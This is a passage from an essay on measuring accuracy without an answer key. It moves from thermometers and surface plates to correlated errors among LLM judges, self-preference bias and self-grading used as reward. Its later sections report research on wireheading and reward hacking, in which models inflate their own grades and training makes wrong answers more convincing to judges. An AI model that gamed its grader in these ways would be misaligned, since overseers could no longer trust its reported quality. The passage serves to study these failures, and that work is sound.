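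Steady readings show that something is stable, but that something may be an error in the instrument. Early thermometers disagreed about the distances between fixed points. A wax that melts at 50 on a mercury thermometer melts at 26 on a water thermometer, and both readings could be repeatable to several decimal places. Only agreement between different methods can show which distances to believe, and only if the methods are unlikely to share an error, which takes some theory to judge.

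Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than Chang allows. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. The NYU notes quote Chang's judgment that each of the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. One of those methods timed how long a hot object took to cool, and another used the expansion of air. Two such different methods would probably not agree unless both were responding to temperature.

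### Making a flat surface without a flat reference

Comparing things of the same kind can sometimes reveal an error they all share. Nineteenth-century engineers needed flat iron plates as references for building machines, but had no flat plate to start from. They could file two plates until they fitted together, but the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* explains that two plates can also fit if one is convex and the other concave. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth, following Henry Maudslay, used three plates.

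Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the middle of the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero. If every pair fits, then

a + b = 0
b + c = 0
a + c = 0

The first two equations show that a equals c. The third then means 2a is zero, so none of the plates has a bulge or a hollow. Engineers test the fit by colouring one plate, pressing it against another and seeing where the colour comes off. They scrape down the high spots and repeat until all three pairs match.

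The method works because putting two plates face to face adds their errors, whereas a balance subtracts one mass from another. If all three plates share a bulge, pressing any two together therefore doubles it instead of cancelling it out. No plate has to be accurate to begin with, but engineers must still trust the geometry and the colour test, and the plates must be too stiff to bend to fit each other.

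But a saddle-shaped error can pass. In *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, Jim Ash shows this with three square sheets of paper. He marks two opposite corners of each sheet H for high and the other two L for low, and lays the sheets side by side, all the same way up. When he folds one sheet over onto another, like closing a book, every H lands on an L, so three identical saddles fit in every pairing. Turning a plate face down swaps its left and right sides, which for a saddle swaps high and low, so the shared error cancels just as it does on a balance. If one plate is then rotated a quarter turn, the high corners meet and the plates no longer fit.

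Ash thought that only flat plates could also pass after a quarter turn. That is wrong, as a 1992 analysis by the optical engineers Ai and Wyant, *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions*, makes clear. Take a plate whose height at the point (x, y) is

xy(x² − y²)

This surface has four high regions alternating with four low ones around its centre. Turning it face down swaps high and low, so three identical plates fit. A quarter turn moves each high region to where another one was, so the plates still fit. An eighth of a turn exposes the error, but a surface with eight high regions and eight low ones would pass that test and need a sixteenth of a turn. Each time the angle is halved, a finer pattern can still go undetected. Ai and Wyant stop at an eighth of a turn because the finer patterns are generally small.

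Metrologists use the same idea in many other instruments. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys ways of measuring parts accurately without an externally calibrated reference. A builder can similarly check a spirit level by reading it, turning it end for end and reading it again. The slope of the shelf changes sign between the two readings but the level's own error doesn't, so the average of the readings is the error. Nobody has found a comparable way to isolate a thermometer's error by reversing it.

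### When nobody knows what the result should be

An engineer can see whether two plates fit, but scientists looking for something nobody has detected before may not know what a correct result would look like. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Scientists need a good detector to find out whether the thing is there, but to know that the detector is good, they have to know whether it gives the right answer. According to a 2002 abstract by Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras on PhilArchive, Collins concludes that scientists have no formal test of an apparatus independent of its results, so the facts alone can't end a controversy.

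Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. Around 1970 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either the waves were real and the other detectors were not good enough, or there were no such waves and something was wrong with Weber's. The critics tested their equipment by sending artificial pulses of energy into it. Their detectors picked up the pulses, but the dispute was partly about whether a gravitational wave would have the same effect.

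The philosopher Allan Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is not typical. In most experiments, scientists have little doubt that the signal they use for calibration is a suitable substitute for the real one. *Experiment in Physics*, in the same encyclopedia, gives the example of a new instrument that scientists first test on phenomena they already know. Franklin and colleagues make a similar reply to the worry that it is circular to use a mercury thermometer, which works by expansion, to test whether things expand when heated. Scientists can first check the thermometer against one that measures the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume.

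Collins also studied researchers trying to copy a new type of laser, and acknowledged that there was never any doubt whether one worked. Franklin takes this as evidence against a general regress. The laser case does show that the regress arises only in some cases. People who build a laser can see what it does without checking it against another laser, whereas Weber and his critics had no accepted example of a gravitational wave.

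Critics could still test Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. His evidence consisted of coincidences, moments when two distant detectors responded together. Nautilus reports that one objection concerned coincidences he had found between data from two detectors taken four hours apart. A real wave would reach both detectors almost simultaneously, so even without knowing what a wave would look like, critics could see that Weber's analysis found coincidences no wave could have caused. By 1975 physicists generally agreed that Weber had not substantiated his claim.

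Franklin thinks the critics had much the better evidence, and the four-hour gap supports this. But the gap doesn't show that the critics' own detectors would have responded to a wave, and the artificial pulses didn't settle that part of Collins's argument either. Physicists finally detected a gravitational wave in 2015, with the two LIGO detectors in the United States. They measured how often chance alone would produce a match by deliberately shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's and counting the matches that remained.

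## Estimating accuracy from agreement, without an answer key

Regnault used disagreement to rule out types of thermometer, but he could not tell from agreement whether the type that passed was right. Statisticians have since shown that if several judges answer the same questions and their mistakes are unrelated, we can work out how often each judge is right from the pattern of their agreement, without knowing any of the correct answers. The judges can be doctors, laboratory tests or language models.

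Medicine needs such methods because many conditions have no gold standard, a test that doctors can treat as always right. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard. Researchers can instead treat one observer, such as a senior doctor, as the standard, but then that doctor's mistakes count against everyone else. If a senior and a junior doctor are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they agree 82% of the time, so the junior doctor appears to be only 82% accurate.

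### Three judges and three agreement rates

Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Assume that each judge is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no, and that a mistake by one judge makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then

agreement rate = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

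This becomes simpler if we measure from chance. Let d = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone flipping a coin and 1 for a perfect judge, and let c = 2 × agreement rate − 1. Substituting these gives

c₁₂ = d₁d₂

and the same for the other two pairs. With only two judges, there is one equation and many solutions. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 1.0 and 0.74. A third judge adds two equations and only one unknown. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels d₂ and d₃, which leaves

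d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree at a rate of 0.74, judges 1 and 3 at 0.66, and judges 2 and 3 at 0.62. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d₁² is 0.64 and d₁ is 0.8. Dividing c₁₂ and c₁₃ by d₁ gives 0.6 for d₂ and 0.4 for d₃. The accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

But 0.64 has another square root, −0.8, which leads to accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If all three judges reversed every answer, they would agree with one another as often as before, so asking more questions could not show which solution is correct. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the data that the judges beat chance. Such evidence about one judge is enough, because the agreement rates then determine the other two judges' accuracies.

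### Methods for real data

Real judges are seldom equally accurate on both answers, and many questions have more than two possible answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often observers make mistakes when filling in patient records. Their procedure can start from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It calculates how often each observer would be wrong if that guess were right, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the observers who now look more accurate. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. The aim is to find the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Starting from the majority vote assumes that most observers are right more often than chance. On yes-or-no questions, starting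 from the opposite of the majority vote would lead to the mirror-image solution, with every answer reversed.

A year later, Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980) showed that two tests are enough if doctors give both to patients from two populations with different rates of the disease. Each patient is positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only or on neither. The shares of these four results add up to 1, so each population gives three independent numbers, and the two together give six. There are also six unknowns: the rate of the disease in each population, and for each test the share of ill patients it misses and the share of healthy patients it flags. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's assumptions. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the two tests' errors must be independent among patients with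 the same true condition. The mirror-image solution remains here too, since exchanging "ill" and "healthy" throughout fits the data equally well.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, uses algebra to solve for the accuracies of three judges who answer yes-or-no questions. The judges can answer a question in eight patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, and each judge's accuracy on those questions and on the rest. Exactly two solutions fit, and Corrada-Emmanuel chooses the one with the higher total accuracy.

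The method did well when Corrada-Emmanuel tried it on US census records. Small neural networks labeled people as employed or not. Each network was trained on different records and different facts about people, to keep their errors nearly independent. On 3,015 of the 20,000 test records, two of three networks chose the first label and the third network chose the second. Majority voting would choose the first label for all of these records. The method estimated that the third network was right on 2,213 of them, and the true figure was 2,149.

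The algebra can also show that the errors were not independent. A judge's accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, such as 17 out of 20, but the solution involves a square root that may be irrational. If it is, the errors on that test were not exactly independent. We learn little from this about how serious the problem is, because even unrelated errors usually overlap slightly by chance.

### When the judges copy

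Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 are copies of each other with an accuracy of 0.7, and that judge 3 is independent and also has an accuracy of 0.7. The copies always agree, so c₁₂ is 1. Each of them agrees with judge 3 at a rate of 0.58, so c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both 0.16. The formula gives

d₁² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1

and so rates the copies at 1.0. For judge 3 it gives d₃ = 0.16, an accuracy of 0.58. All three judges are equally good, but the formula treats the copies' perfect agreement as evidence that they are perfect, and then marks down the independent judge for differing from them.

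A fourth judge can expose this. Four judges have six agreement rates and only four unknown accuracies, and if their errors are independent, then

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

If the fourth judge is also independent and has an accuracy of 0.7, the first product is 0.16 and the other two are about 0.026, so something is wrong. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses a similar idea, evaluating four classifiers three at a time and comparing the results.

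But this check fails if all the judges depend on the same source. Suppose four judges look up every answer in one encyclopedia, which is right 70% of the time, and each misreads it 5% of the time. Any two of them agree at a rate of 0.905, so every c is 0.81 and the three products match perfectly. The formula gives each judge an accuracy of 0.95, which is how often they report the encyclopedia correctly, but their real accuracy is 0.68. Adding a hundred more judges who use the same encyclopedia wouldn't help, because their shared source produces the same pattern of agreement that the truth would.

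The same problem arises when judges give numerical scores. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) considers developers who compare a panel of judges with outside reference scores that may share the judges' bias. With at least two judges and two sets of reference scores, Sunkavalli's method can estimate how much of the bias each set shares, if a single common bias explains all the shared error. A further bias that affected every judge and every reference score equally would count as quality. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, and neither met the method's assumptions.

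### Shared errors among language models

Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models give the same answers than their accuracies alone would explain. They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were right. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

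More accurate models might both be more similar to good judges and deserve higher marks. Goel and colleagues therefore controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. It also reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

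Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern. If a key is wrong, two good models will both contradict it and appear to share an error, and the better the models are, the larger the share of their apparent errors that come from faulty keys. But faulty keys can't explain all of it, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) also found correlated errors on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

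Shared errors reduce what a panel of judges can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes for a panel of k judges:

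effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges this is 2.18. Adding similar judges can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if they were independent.

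Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes on three other sets of questions, including one on which it was about 93% accurate.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid and Skene's procedure and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli gave them the right answers to work from. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. That was less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

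An obvious remedy is to combine models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues show why this may disappoint. Let p₁ and p₂ be two judges' false-positive rates, meaning the shares of false claims that they accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If the worse judge makes every error the better one makes, both will accept 5%, ten times as many, although neither judge has become less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted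 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, mixing families didn't lower that share. The first term of the formula, which depends only on accuracy, made up about half of the total, and mixing families didn't reduce it.

Judges can also share a source unrelated to their training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language model for grading against written criteria. Three language models graded the same items and repeated the decision model's error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. One explanation the paper considers is that a criterion's wording may point clearly to one answer, so every judge gives that answer even when the correct label differs. The criterion would then be their shared source, like the encyclopedia that the four imaginary judges relied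 on.

### What contradictions can prove

A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, whatever the correct answers are. Gorbett and colleagues use this to find shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and show the two claims to each judge separately. Exactly one of them is true, so if two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one.

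If the judges instead accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are still perfectly consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish them from judges who are right using unlabelled answers alone. The answers give only a lower and an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. The lower limit is the share of pairs on which both judges accept both claims, and the upper limit is the share on which they accept at least one claim in common. If two judges choose the same single claim in every pair, the limits are 0% and 100%.

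In practice the lower limit missed much of the shared error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers, depending on the dataset. The procedure of Dawid and Skene can underestimate error, because it treats agreement on a false claim as a sign that the claim is true. When Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of shared errors, the real rate was above that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models on claims about film reviews.

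*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, which tests LLM judges only on consistency because human labels are expensive and people often disagree. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers to a question twice, once in each order. One score is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

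Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from one model. People contradicted one another on 33% of the harder pairs, and Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are not a reliable gold standard. But they showed the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figure measures disagreement between people rather than self-contradiction, which is what the models' figures measure.

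A judge that always preferred the longer answer would get a perfect result on SAGE, because the order of presentation doesn't affect length and lengths always form a consistent ranking. To show that their scores were related to accuracy, Feng and colleagues compared them with error rates on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks with labelled answers. Across the 13 models, the rank correlations were about 0.8 with LLMBar and 0.9 with RewardBench 2. SAGE can therefore score a new judge without labels, but it took labelled benchmarks to show that its scores are related to accuracy.

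That evidence covers judges as they were in 2025, and it may not hold for judges that developers have trained to be consistent. Gorbett and colleagues found this problem in a small experiment, where they trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. They trained one group on only one claim from each pair of opposite claims, and another group on both. On one set of yes-or-no questions, contradictions revealed 20% of the errors that pairs of classifiers shared in the first group, but only 5% in the second. The second group had learned to give opposite answers to opposite claims, so when they were wrong, they were usually wrong about both.

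### Alarms from disagreement

If two judges disagree about a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this logic to detect when a group of judges can't all meet a required accuracy. The method goes through every possible make-up of the answer key and raises an alarm if none would let all the judges meet the requirement.

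Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, applies it to 25 comparisons between answers by two models, A and B. The graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators. One grader preferred A 5 times and B 10 times, with 10 ties, while the other preferred A 4 times and B 18 times, with 3 ties. Suppose we require each grader to be right on more than two-thirds of the comparisons that A really won, and likewise for B's wins and for ties. One grader chose A only 4 times, and 4 out of 6 is exactly two-thirds, so A can have won at most 5 comparisons. Likewise, B can have won at most 14, and there can be at most 4 ties. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must fail the requirement, whatever the answer key is.

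The counts in this example don't support Corrada-Emmanuel's claim that any requirement above about 46% would set off the alarm. If A had won 6 comparisons and B 15, with 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of A's wins, of B's wins and of the ties. But when Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with the votes of human experts, one had recognised only one of A's 4 wins and the other only one of the 7 ties. An alarm set at 50% should therefore have stayed silent even though both graders were failing.

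When the alarm goes off, it doesn't show which judge is at fault. The answer key may be the problem, and Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating any proposed key as one more test-taker. If the judges agree on everything, the alarm can't rule anything out, since they may all be right or all be wrong.

### Programs that test themselves

For some computer programs, mathematicians can state exactly what a consistency check cannot rule out. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test certain programs using mainly their own outputs. Suppose a program is meant to multiply a whole number from 0 to 100 by 3 and give the remainder after dividing by 101. The correct function is linear, so f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), again taking remainders. A tester can pick x and y at random and check whether the program's outputs obey this rule. For example, a correct program gives 60 for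 20 and 90 for 30. These add up to 150, which leaves a remainder of 49, the same as the program's output for 50.

A program that passes nearly every such test must match some linear function on nearly every input, so a program with many scattered errors would fail. But there are 101 linear functions of this kind, one for each possible multiplier, and they all pass every test, including the one that multiplies by 5 and the one that always outputs 0. To identify the right one, the tester needs a fact from outside the program, such as that adding 1 to the input should add 3 to the output.

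In general, a consistency check rules out some possibilities but leaves others that fit the system's own outputs equally well, and an anchor has to identify the right one. What the anchor must supply depends on how many possibilities remain. For three independent judges, two remain, and it is enough to know that one judge beats chance. But if two judges choose the same claim in each of 50 pairs of opposite claims, all 2⁵⁰ combinations of right and wrong choices fit their answers, and learning the truth about one pair settles only that pair.

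Estimating a judge's accuracy doesn't require labels for every question. The formula rated the two copies at 1.0 when their real accuracy was 0.7. If someone who knew the right answers checked ten of the copies' answers, chosen at random, there would be a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake, which would disprove the perfect rating. Checking a hundred would usually estimate their accuracy to within about nine percentage points.

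## Language models that grade themselves

A language model sometimes judges its own answers. If it scores them too high, comparisons with other models become unfair. If developers also train the model on those scores, it may learn to earn higher scores without getting better at the task.

### Self-preference

A language model judging its own answers against another model's often picks its own. That choice may be correct, because a strong model's answers often are better. Self-preference is the part of this tendency that the quality of the answers doesn't justify. To measure it, researchers need a separate judgment of which answer is better.

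*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used judges from other model families to check whether Llama-3.1-8B was justified in preferring its own summaries. Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama chose between the two summaries of each article. Three "gold judges" (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then voted on the same pairs. When Llama picked its own summary, the researchers called the choice legitimate if most gold judges agreed and illegitimate if most preferred GPT-3.5's. They also checked 283 of the gold verdicts by hand.

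They then tried to remove the bias by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to Llama's internal activity while it judged. Three of the four vectors they tested reversed 97% of the illegitimate choices. But the same three also reversed between 47% and 93% of the legitimate ones. Someone who counted only how often Llama picked itself would have thought that the treatment worked. The gold judges showed that it had mostly turned Llama against its own summaries, good and bad. (They are an imperfect anchor, since four language models may all like the same faults in a summary.)

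A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, take a question that the judge got wrong and run two comparisons. In the first, the judge chooses between its own answer and a correct one. In the second, another model's wrong answer replaces the judge's. They measure self-preference as how much more often the judge chooses its own wrong answer than the other model's.

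Over 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 31% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 36% of the time. Some larger models did show a bias toward their own answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65% of the time and for other models' about 42% of the time.

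This changes the explanation for the errors more than it reduces the risk. A judge that votes for 42% of other models' wrong answers isn't favoring its own answers in those cases, but anyone who used its votes as rewards would still reward many mistakes.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, seeing every pair in both orders. They recorded how often a model picked its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

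Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest preference for other models' answers, picking its own in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%.

However, the subtraction removes less of a judge's general bias, such as a bias toward long answers, than Yang and colleagues intend. In the baseline, each answer in a pair is the designated one in turn, so a bias toward the longer answer raises the rate in one turn and lowers it in the other. The baseline therefore measures only how often the judge keeps its choice when the order changes. If LongCat tends to choose long answers and also writes long answers, that still counts as self-preference.

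### Labels of authorship

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own writing style from the test. They asked ten models, including the frontier models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was a ready-made sentence about an event, character, setting or style, so the models wrote no text of their own. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

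Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that allowed for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. They also found no significant self-preference overall when they kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them.

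That result may not carry over to ordinary text. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but a judge may not detect such faint patterns. The same ten judges' ratings define quality here, so any taste they all shared would count as quality.

The second half of the study doesn't have this weakness. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and showed them again, labelled either as the judge's own or as another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whoever had really made the selection. Since each selection appeared under both labels, the difference shows that some scores must be wrong, even without an anchor.

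All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with the blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own and barely changed the rest, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as others'. Six judges did both. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

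Developers can hide which model wrote an answer when they compare finished ones, but they can't easily do this when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation shows that the model wrote it.

### When the grade is the reward

Generous grades do more damage in training. Suppose a model writes an answer and then grades it between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward. A model that always writes "1" gets the full reward however bad its answers are, which is more than the average reward of a model that sometimes makes mistakes and grades itself honestly.

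Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that this holds over any number of steps. Let each reward be worth γ times as much as one a step earlier, where γ is less than 1. Always writing "1" earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

and no policy can earn more. A model that grades itself honestly once, and then does as well as possible for ever after, earns at most

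r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference is 1 − r, so the model gets less reward each time it grades itself honestly. Researchers call inflating one's own reward in this way wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of looking for food.

The proof identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but training might not find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: telling whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. They compared three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the reward was the same, but the model also graded itself. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

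Under the third condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards, its external score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, about 0.20, perhaps because right and wrong are clearer there. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades, but still got 75% of the sums right.

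The 0.92 figure overstates the dishonesty. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so an honest grade can be far above it. Comparing the second and third conditions is more informative, because they used the same prompts and differed only in the reward. Making the grade count toward the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation.

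Once a model gives every answer a 1, its rewards no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. The model then learns nothing about the task from training, for the same reason that Roxanne learned nothing from a check that her gauge was bound to pass.

### The hidden-anchor audit

To stop a model from writing its own reward, developers can have it grade each answer in a separate step, where it acts as a judge and sees only the question and the answer. The model can then raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge accepts, and these can include wrong answers that are convincing.

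Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether training a model on its own judgments makes its answers more correct or only more convincing. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Zhou used the answer key only to measure accuracy on 1,319 other questions.

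Over two rounds of training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. Anyone who relied on the judge would have concluded that the model had become almost always right, although about four in five of its answers were still wrong.

The gap between the two figures depends on two kinds of error. Let a be the model's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so

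pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR

Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)FPR − a·FNR

In one run, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while the false-negative rate stayed near 0.04. With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap after training is 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.04, or 0.72, and almost all of it comes from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

The formula also shows why the problem is worst for models that make many mistakes. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap afterwards was only 0.09. Because a pass rate can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a for any judge, if the pass rate and a come from the same answers. In that case the experiments could not have refuted this rule, though Zhou presents it as a prediction that they could have refuted. The experiments do show how close to the limit training can push the gap.

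To test whether the judge's rewards were responsible, Zhou repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The gap changed by less than 0.01, while accuracy rose by 0.03. The model also hadn't merely learned to write longer answers, since the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter after training than before.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

The model had learned to satisfy one judge, so a different judge might have caught the errors. Zhou gave the same answers to other models, and these are the shares of wrong answers they accepted in one run.

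| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Llama and Gemma played no part in the training, yet both accepted more wrong answers after it. In the mildest of three runs, even a panel that required Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The average across the three runs was 65%.

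The panel fails mostly because each judge accepts so many wrong answers, and only partly because the judges share errors. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would still have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 47%, of the wrong answers.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

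The same thing can happen without any training. Zhou had a smaller model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, judge them all, and submit one that it accepted. When the model had one program to choose from, its pass rate as a judge was 20 percentage points higher than the share that worked. With 16, the gap grew to 59 points, although the share of submitted programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The extra programs mainly gave the model more chances to find one that looked right.

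The inflation doesn't always occur. Zhou repeated the main experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge. The pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

### Answering before judging

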